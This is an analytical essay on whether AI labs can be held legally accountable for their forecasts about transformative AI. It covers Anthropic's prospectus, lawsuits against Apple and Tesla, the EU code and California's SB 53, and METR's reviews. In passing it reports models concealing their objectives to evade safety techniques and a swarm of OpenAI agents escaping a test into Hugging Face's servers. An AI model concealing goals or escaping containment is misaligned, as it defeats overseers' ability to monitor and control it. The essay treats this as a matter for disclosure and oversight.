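Three days after the filing, the Anthropic Institute published a policy paper, *When AI Builds Itself*. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the paper said that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that a typical engineer shipped about eight times as much a day as in 2024. Those were striking figures for investors, although the paper also made a case for pausing AI. A private company going public may keep publishing ordinary factual information that it regularly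 gives customers, but the rule that allows this doesn't cover forecasts.

These rules may soon loosen. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, would welcome changes, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). Croke Fairchild's *Client Alert* (2026) describes a May 2026 proposal to let companies continue more of their usual communications around an offering. This would be separate from the 1995 safe harbor, which the act also lets the SEC extend to IPOs by rule.

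### Anthropic's essays and its prospectus

Anthropic had been writing about transformative AI for years before it filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, so the filing gives an unusual chance to see what a lab does with its claims once it can be sued over them. In September, The State of AI, a small news site, had argued that existential risk had been an "unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss, because doing so set the company apart from its rivals and had no downside. Lawyers would now have to describe that risk in a document that directors sign. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) tried drafting the risk factor itself.

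According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it believed AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater impact than industrialization or electricity. This is as strong a claim about transformative AI as any lab has made. But it gives no timeframe more specific than "rapidly", and it begins with "we believe", so an investor suing over it would have to use one of Kagan's three arguments.

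Anthropic had been more exact elsewhere. The table compares what the company and Amodei have told the public with how the company handled the same subjects in the filing.

| Subject | Essays, interviews and reports | The prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | More than 80% of merged code | "A large and growing share of our code" |
| Medicine | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, once powerful AI exists | AI will "profoundly accelerate" progress, "potentially curing diseases" |
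| Jobs | Half of entry-level office jobs could go, with unemployment of 10–20%, within five years | "Economic disruption", on a larger scale than past technologies caused |
| Catastrophe | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% | "Concerns have been raised" about existential risks |
| AI speeding up AI research | Less than a factor of two (August) | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own threshold (November) |

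The first four rows no longer include the number. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, collected the passages on medicine and jobs, along with an even more cautious one about a molecular machine Claude had already discovered. Anthropic wrote that it "might have the potential" to become a new tool for biologists, "perhaps" one that edits genes. Biologists can examine the discovery, but Anthropic still hedged its usefulness three times in one sentence.

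Legal caution does not explain all of this difference, since a prospectus has to describe a company while Amodei's essays discuss the world. He also hedged heavily in the essays for reasons unrelated to securities law. But the code figure is a fact about Anthropic that the company had published less than five months earlier, so it is harder to see why investors should get the vaguer version in the risk factors.

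### The danger, in the passive voice

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public. In the best-known sentence, Anthropic cites concerns "both within our organization" and among outside researchers and officials that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. This sentence is very safe to publish because nobody could show that such concerns had not been raised, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to a view on whether they are right.

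Some people at the company have put a number on the risk. Besides Amodei's estimate of 10–25%, Evan Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, gave an estimate in September of more than 10% within a decade. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) printed Hubinger's estimate alongside its account of an earlier draft. An investor might argue that "concerns have been raised" is misleading if the chief executive thinks the chance could be one in four. Anthropic could reply that Amodei had said so in public many times, and courts often accept that investors weren't misled about public information.

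Two readers of Anthropic's S-1 had nearly opposite impressions of it. Turner thought the company was asking investors to believe in something far outside normal technology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, playing down the danger to sound as normal as it could. Turner was comparing the prospectus with other technology companies' pitches, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's own people say, and both comparisons seem fair.

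The length of the risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing doesn't show which risks worry the company most. The warnings fill 93 of the 335 pages, but Jay Ritter, an IPO scholar at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. Lawyers have a reason to list everything, because even without the safe harbor, judges may dismiss a suit over a forecast if the company clearly warned investors of what went wrong. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors that its safety views might themselves attract hostile regulation.

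Some of the warnings are more useful because a company would be unlikely to put them in an advertisement. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic conceded in the draft that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

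The filing also shows what Anthropic thinks it must do to compete. In an essay on September 12, Amodei had called for slower AI development. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that call alongside METR's finding that the company was speeding up. In the prospectus six weeks later, on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic made recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and told investors that the company would lose to its rivals without it. Amodei had asked for everyone to slow down together, so both statements can be sincere, but an investor who had read only the essay would have had a poor idea of the plan.

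### "May imminently meet"

The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern. On November 2, Anthropic amended the filing to add a sentence about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Anthropic wrote that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger extra safety rules (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

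This is close to a checkable forecast, because the event has a written definition and "imminently" is a much tighter deadline than "rapidly". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the definition as two tests. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in its models at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

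Cotra's own reading of METR's report, published three days after the amendment, was that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If so, the word "may" could be a legal problem, because the Ninth Circuit has allowed investors to sue companies for warning that something *could* happen when it already had. In one case, Google's parent company warned of possible security problems after its staff had found a flaw that exposed users' data. In another, Facebook described the misuse of its users' data as a possibility. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the case, so the Ninth Circuit's rule still applies in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

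Anthropic would have a reasonable defense. METR's central estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, with a wide margin on either side, and deciding what caused the speed-up is a matter of judgment. Anthropic had also warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred" (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO statement*). Investors would also have to show that the wording cost them money. Many would welcome news that AI was speeding up the company's research, so a suit would make sense only if the extra safety rules delayed a product or the share price fell for some similar reason.

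Liability may not be the reason for the new sentence in the prospectus. It would explain why the sentence is closer to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report than to the public one, which the company released when no shareholder could sue over a prospectus. But three months had passed since that report, and Anthropic knew METR was about to publish, so a prospectus that left the subject out would have looked incomplete within the week.

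Anthropic's amended filing is exact about money. It reports third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion and about $895.4 billion in commitments for computing power and other purchases. The commitment to Google's cloud had risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week. Liability seems to have made Anthropic precise about what accountants can verify and fairly candid about its current problems. But the filing gives investors fewer claims they can check about the arrival and effects of transformative AI than Amodei's essays did.

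The roadshow video, in which executives pitch the shares to investors, was vaguer still. "I think if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles," Amodei said. A separate part of the 1933 act covers what sellers tell buyers in such presentations, but a statement hedged with "I think", "if" and "can" would give a plaintiff very little basis for a claim.

### Siri and self-driving cars

Apple made more specific claims in June 2024, when it announced a more personal version of Siri, its voice assistant, that would use what was on a user's screen and find things in their messages and email. It advertised these features in its campaign for the iPhone 16, which went on sale that September. In one commercial, an actor asks Siri for the name of someone she met at a café months earlier, and Siri answers. In March 2025, Apple said the features would take longer and withdrew the commercial.

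Customers sued within two weeks, arguing that they had bought phones, or paid more for them, because of features that did not exist. Apple reportedly agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to settle these claims without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement doesn't cover a separate suit that shareholders filed in June 2025. The shareholders allege that Apple had no working prototype when it announced the features and misled investors about how long the features would take to build. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, has said that the company showed real working software that turned out not to be reliable enough. Much of the shareholders' case depends on which account is right, and Apple's engineering records should help establish that.

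Tesla's customers have waited longer. In October 2016 the company announced that all its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving, and Musk said a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, which did not happen. In 2019 he said he was very confident that Tesla would have robotaxis the following year. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Tesla would have to replace the computers in many older cars whose owners had paid for self-driving.

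Shareholders and customers both sued Tesla over these claims, with different results so far. In September 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a shareholders' suit, holding among other things that the safe harbor protected statements about Tesla's plans for the technology. In August 2025 another judge in the same court, Rita Lin, allowed thousands of California customers to sue as a group. Their common questions were whether the cars lacked the sensors they needed and whether Tesla had failed to demonstrate a long autonomous drive. The customers had a stronger case because "this car has the hardware" describes the car as sold, even though it took years of failed forecasts to show that the statement might be false.

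California's motor vehicle regulator brought its own case against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was misleading, but put off suspending Tesla's license to sell cars to give the company time to fix the marketing. It dropped the threatened suspension in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state, and the case ended without anyone having to decide when cars would drive themselves.

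### False claims about AI

Regulators have mostly acted against companies that misdescribed what their AI could already do. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors. He allegedly told them that AI completed almost all of the app's purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were doing them by hand. Nate was a private company, so labs that aren't publicly traded can face this kind of case too.

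The FTC's case against Workado is closer to the claims that labs make at a launch. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general writing. The FTC could in principle bring a similar case over a benchmark score reported with the wrong settings, although OpenAI described the settings when it reported 25% for o3, and that report was not an offer to customers.

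In the other case, DoNotPay had called its chatbot "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle. "Ph.D.-level" similarly compares a model with human professionals, but OpenAI at least had scores on difficult science questions to support its claim. Altman was also talking about intelligence in general, while DoNotPay was offering to do a particular job that people would otherwise pay for. A lab would be taking a bigger legal risk by selling a model as a replacement for a radiologist than by calling it brilliant.

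### Why forecasts of AGI rarely reach a courtroom

A plaintiff suing over a forecast of AGI would have to prove much the same elements as one suing Apple, but the evidence would be very different.

| What the person suing must show | Advertised Siri features | "AGI by 2030" |
|---|---|---|
| What the company promised | Named functions on a particular phone | An ability that experts define differently |
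| That the claim was false when made | Records of how well the software worked | Proof that executives didn't believe it |
| That it affected a purchase | Buyers saw the commercials | Investors had dozens of other forecasts to consider |
| The loss | Part of the price of a phone | A fall in share price with many possible causes |

Filing deadlines are another obstacle. Investors must generally sue over a registration statement within three years of the offering, which for Anthropic means by November 2029. If AI has not transformed every sector of the economy by 2035, that failure will come too late for a suit under the 1933 act. The outer limit for fraud suits is five years. Investors could in theory sue before a prediction fails, because the question is whether the statement was false when Anthropic made it, but people rarely look through a company's old emails until something has gone wrong.

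In August 2018 Musk posted that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him within two months, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, although a jury later cleared him in a suit by investors. The funding claim was about a present fact and could be checked against what he had arranged by that day. He has faced no legal penalty for his forecasts of AI smarter than any human, even though by his own account they have failed more plainly.

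Even a vague forecast can be used as evidence in a lawsuit. If a lab's website said powerful AI "will emerge" while its internal estimates gave that a 10% chance by 2027, an investor suing the lab could use both documents to argue that the website was misleading. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, adds a narrower duty not to mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

### Would more liability silence the labs?

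Making labs legally liable for their long-range claims as well could lead them to stop making useful ones. Amodei's statement that he was about 50% confident of a "country of geniuses" within one to three years helped people judge Anthropic's other claims, and he made it voluntarily. A cautious lawyer would have told him to say that progress was hard to predict. The prospectus is some evidence for this worry, since Anthropic wrote it under the strictest liability it will face and left out most of the numbers Amodei had given elsewhere.

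Research on the 1995 act supports this. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson reported in 2001 that technology companies issued more earnings and sales forecasts after Congress protected such forecasts, especially the companies most at risk of being sued. The increase suggests that fear of lawsuits had been keeping some companies quiet, though more forecasts aren't necessarily better, and these could be checked within about a year.

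Legal liability could discourage warnings as well as promises. If shareholders used every admission that a model had misbehaved as evidence in a lawsuit, labs would have a reason to look less hard for misbehavior. Corso (2026), in *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*, reported that the SEC's Atkins had floated protecting companies from shareholder suits over not disclosing how highly publicized events affect their business. Companies would then have less reason to pad their filings, but investors might also learn less about how a much-discussed technology was affecting the companies they own.

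The objection is strongest against punishing forecasts that turn out wrong, which US law already avoids. It is much weaker against punishing a company for publishing a forecast its executives don't believe, because nobody benefits from hearing it. An honest lab that publishes an estimate of 30% has little to fear under *Omnicare* if its internal documents give the same figure. But it may still have to pay lawyers to prove that, and even a suit it is sure to win can take years, so its lawyers will probably still prefer "could" to a number.

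## Disclosure rules, outside review and proposals

Lawsuits over a lab's claims usually come after somebody has lost money, and a lab can avoid most of them by saying less. Disclosure rules instead require a lab to put certain things on record. The European Union and California both have such rules for the most capable models. The drafters were more concerned with disasters than with hype, so the rules cover claims about future AI mainly where they concern danger.

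| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about the future that it covers | When a lab expects to reach its next level of dangerous capability | Catastrophic risk from the lab's own frontier models |
| Who can read them | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public, except for assessments of internal use |
| Who enforces the law | The European Commission | California's Attorney General |
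| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Start date | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 |

### Europe's request for dates

Labs can follow the EU code to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act, but they can also choose another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

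Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A lab that signs it must divide serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, into tiers of increasing danger. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the lab must explain its assumptions.

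This is most of what a checkable forecast needs. The tiers have to be measurable, unlike "powerful AI". If a lab gave a 20% chance of reaching its next cyber tier by mid-2027 and a 70% chance by the end of 2028, the AI Office could score both figures. But the lab defines the tiers itself and is usually the first to judge whether a model has reached one. The lab could also give a range such as "2027 to 2035", which is so wide that it would be very unlikely to prove wrong.

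The public may never see the estimates, because labs give their full safety frameworks to the AI Office but only have to publish a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Labs are unlikely to have overlooked the request, since a free template from METR (2025) has a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

The Commission can fine a lab for giving misleading information in response to a formal request, but not for an honest estimate that turns out wrong. The fine can be up to 3% of the lab's annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for a company earning at Anthropic's third-quarter rate for a full year. The Commission has had this power for only four months.

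### California's ban on false statements

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and only these larger companies face fines.

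How much the ban covers depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

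So a lab can exaggerate how soon AGI will arrive or how many jobs AI will replace without breaking this law. It would break it by calling its next model harmless when its own tests had shown the opposite. In principle, it could also break it by exaggerating the danger. Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that AI destroys humanity probably doesn't break the law, because it concerns AI in general and he seems to believe it.

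Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic, which supported the bill, earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The exemption has a good purpose, though, because without it labs might stop talking about catastrophic risk.

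Another amendment concerned models that a lab uses internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. The Legislature instead exempted the summaries from the state's public records law, so officials, but not journalists, can compare what a lab says privately with what it says in public.

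In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If a company's description of its current safeguards is open to dispute, the Attorney General will find it much harder to prove that its description of a danger two years away is false.

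### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Neither law gives the public an independent opinion on whether a lab's risk assessment is any good. Anthropic has invited METR to provide one.

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, among other subjects. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, noted that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The argument for "low" has eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic also included a review of the assessment by Claude, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

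*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept its conclusions.

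Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because models will become more capable, and a "low" rating for July's models is therefore little guide to the rating for models a year later.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Some of the examples they read do not appear in the public version, and those examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

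METR had already criticized Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR then prepared an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. So a reviewer with no legal power can still get a lab to change what it publishes, at least if the lab cares about the reviewer's opinion.

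A lab that sets its own safety threshold can also change it. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research between the February and August reports. The new threshold may well be better, but someone comparing the two reports has to check whether "low" means the same thing in both.

### More access, less evidence in public

METR had much better access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave METR internal training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and time with researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions.

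The reviewers also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so they could place models the company never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold. A lab could publish this date for every model, perhaps after a few months' delay, without explaining how it built any of them. People who judge a lab's progress by its launches would then know how far those launches lagged behind internal use.

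Anthropic redacted nothing in October, when METR had seen little, but in November, when METR had seen a great deal, it redacted most of the important evidence. The November terms still let METR tell readers that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. Brinsa reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

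In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR also suggested that saying roughly two would have told readers more, since one of the company's own indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic, however, thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, though labs give it free use of their models. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, and that the rules for accountants who audit a company would probably disqualify it.

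Gyges was responding to Amodei's promise in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Amodei compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they regulate. The comparison is too generous, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its supervisor. But Gyges wrote before METR's October review called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate", which a reviewer merely protecting a friend would not have done.

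METR has also assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). xAI did not take part. A lab with something to hide can decline to participate, and the only penalty is what people infer from its absence.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on a lab's staff, who know which documents exist and which matter. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute over how they had handled information.

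In a statement quoted in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared some of it with an outside organization that evaluates AI models. On October 9 OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

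The researchers disagree, Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a break-in in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

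Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break the rules about what to share with it. OpenAI has not said what information was involved, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. All three researchers had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI in September. Korbak had also criticized some of the company's practices and said he was "very happy" to be allowed to do so. Tech Times UK found no reporting that linked these comments to the dismissals.

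Whoever is right, other employees will have noticed the dismissals. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If staff now clear every message to an evaluator with a lawyer, the evaluator will learn little beyond the answers to its questions, and evaluators often don't know what to ask. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) described the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators. A written agreement on what staff may share, and with whom, would have settled much of it in advance.

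SB 53 would probably not have helped them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law forbids retaliation against employees who report certain dangers. But the law only protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to an outside evaluator such as METR.

### A panel to decide whether AGI has arrived

The AGI panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on in October 2025 covered only a declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object.

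That made the panel unusual. When an executive tells reporters that AGI has arrived, neither side loses money if the claim is false. Here, independent experts would have examined a premature declaration, and a rich company would have had a strong reason to help them find its flaws. But the announcement did not name the experts or give the definition they would use, so the two companies might have ended up in an expensive dispute over the meaning of AGI.

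Six months later, in April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI removed most of the reason for having a panel. They announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap. By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September, the payments no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived. The panel is not known to have ruled on anything.

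### Publishing forecasts, or sealing them

A simpler idea is for labs to publish the forecasts they already use. A company that orders computing power years ahead must have some view of what its models will be able to do. Every six months, OpenAI could publish its estimated probability of having an automated researcher by March 2028, along with a written test for whether it has one. People could score the forecasts when that date came and, until then, compare them with what executives were telling investors.

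Labs would object that this gives away secrets. If a lab's figure jumped from 20% to 60% between one report and the next, its rivals would conclude that something had worked and might guess what. Rivals and governments might also speed up to avoid losing. This is a serious objection, but vague claims can start a race too. A rival that hears only "soon" has to guess the figure, and a nervous one will guess high, so publishing a figure of 20% might calm it down.

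Labs could instead have a trusted body publish the average of their estimates. If three labs privately gave 20%, 50% and 80%, the body would publish 50%, and outsiders wouldn't learn which lab gave which estimate. Each lab could still work out the average of the other two (the first would get 65%), so the method hides more when more labs take part. The EU code already allows labs to draw on joint forecasts for their estimates. But an average gives no individual lab a track record.

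Another way to protect secrets is to commit to a forecast now and reveal it later. Scientists have done this for centuries. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a jumble of letters, and he gave the solution two years later, which proved he had known the law in 1676. The modern version uses a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string or write a different document that produces the same string. A lab would publish the string now and the forecast in 2028.

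The forecast needs some padding. If it consisted only of "March 2028", a rival could run every month until 2050 through the same function, fewer than 300 of them, and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the document prevents this.

A lab could also easily cheat by sealing ten forecasts, one for each year from 2027 to 2036, and opening only the one that came true. Someone outside the lab therefore has to keep a register of every sealed forecast and make sure the lab opens them all. The staff who write the forecasts might still skew their numbers, knowing that the public will eventually read them. The lab's lawyers may also oppose the idea, because investors could use an opened forecast in a lawsuit.

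Sealed forecasts are mainly useful as a deterrent. An executive who knows that the company's real estimate will come out in two years may be more careful about contradicting it today. The forecasts don't help anyone who has to make a decision before they are opened.

### Judges, bets and markets

OpenAI wrote the definition of a research intern and then announced that it had met its own definition. It could avoid the same complaint in 2028 by choosing independent judges now and agreeing with them on what an automated researcher must do. The judges would need to test the system themselves. They should also keep some tasks secret until the test, because otherwise the lab could train a model that passes but can do little else.

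A small working example is the bet that Gary Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. It covers ten tasks, including writing a Pulitzer-caliber book and making a Nobel-caliber discovery. If a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds Brundage should have wanted to be at least 91% sure, so the bet also indicates roughly how confident he was, which few lab executives ever disclose.

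Bets of this size wouldn't make a billionaire more careful about forecasts. Earlier in 2024, Marcus had offered to bet Musk $1 million against Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025, and Musk did not accept. That proves little, since $1 million is too small a sum to matter to him and people decline bets for many reasons.

Another problem with bets on catastrophe is that the winner can't collect if the catastrophe happens. To get around this, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here in 2030.

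A prediction market turns many people's bets into a price. A contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2031 should cost about 50 cents if traders think the chance is 50%. But their money would be tied up for five years. If they could earn 4% a year elsewhere, 50 cents in 2031 is worth only 41 cents today, so they would pay no more than 41 cents for either this contract or the opposite one, which pays $1 if AGI does not arrive. At any price between 41 and 59 cents, traders who think the chance is 50% have no reason to trade. A lab that wanted to look promising could push the price up to 59 cents without giving them a reason to bet against it, unless the market pays interest on traders' money, as some do.

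Prediction markets on the next model don't tie up money for long, but lab employees may already know the outcome. In February 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Some economists would let insiders trade because they make the price more accurate, but an engineer who has bet that a model will be late can also delay it.
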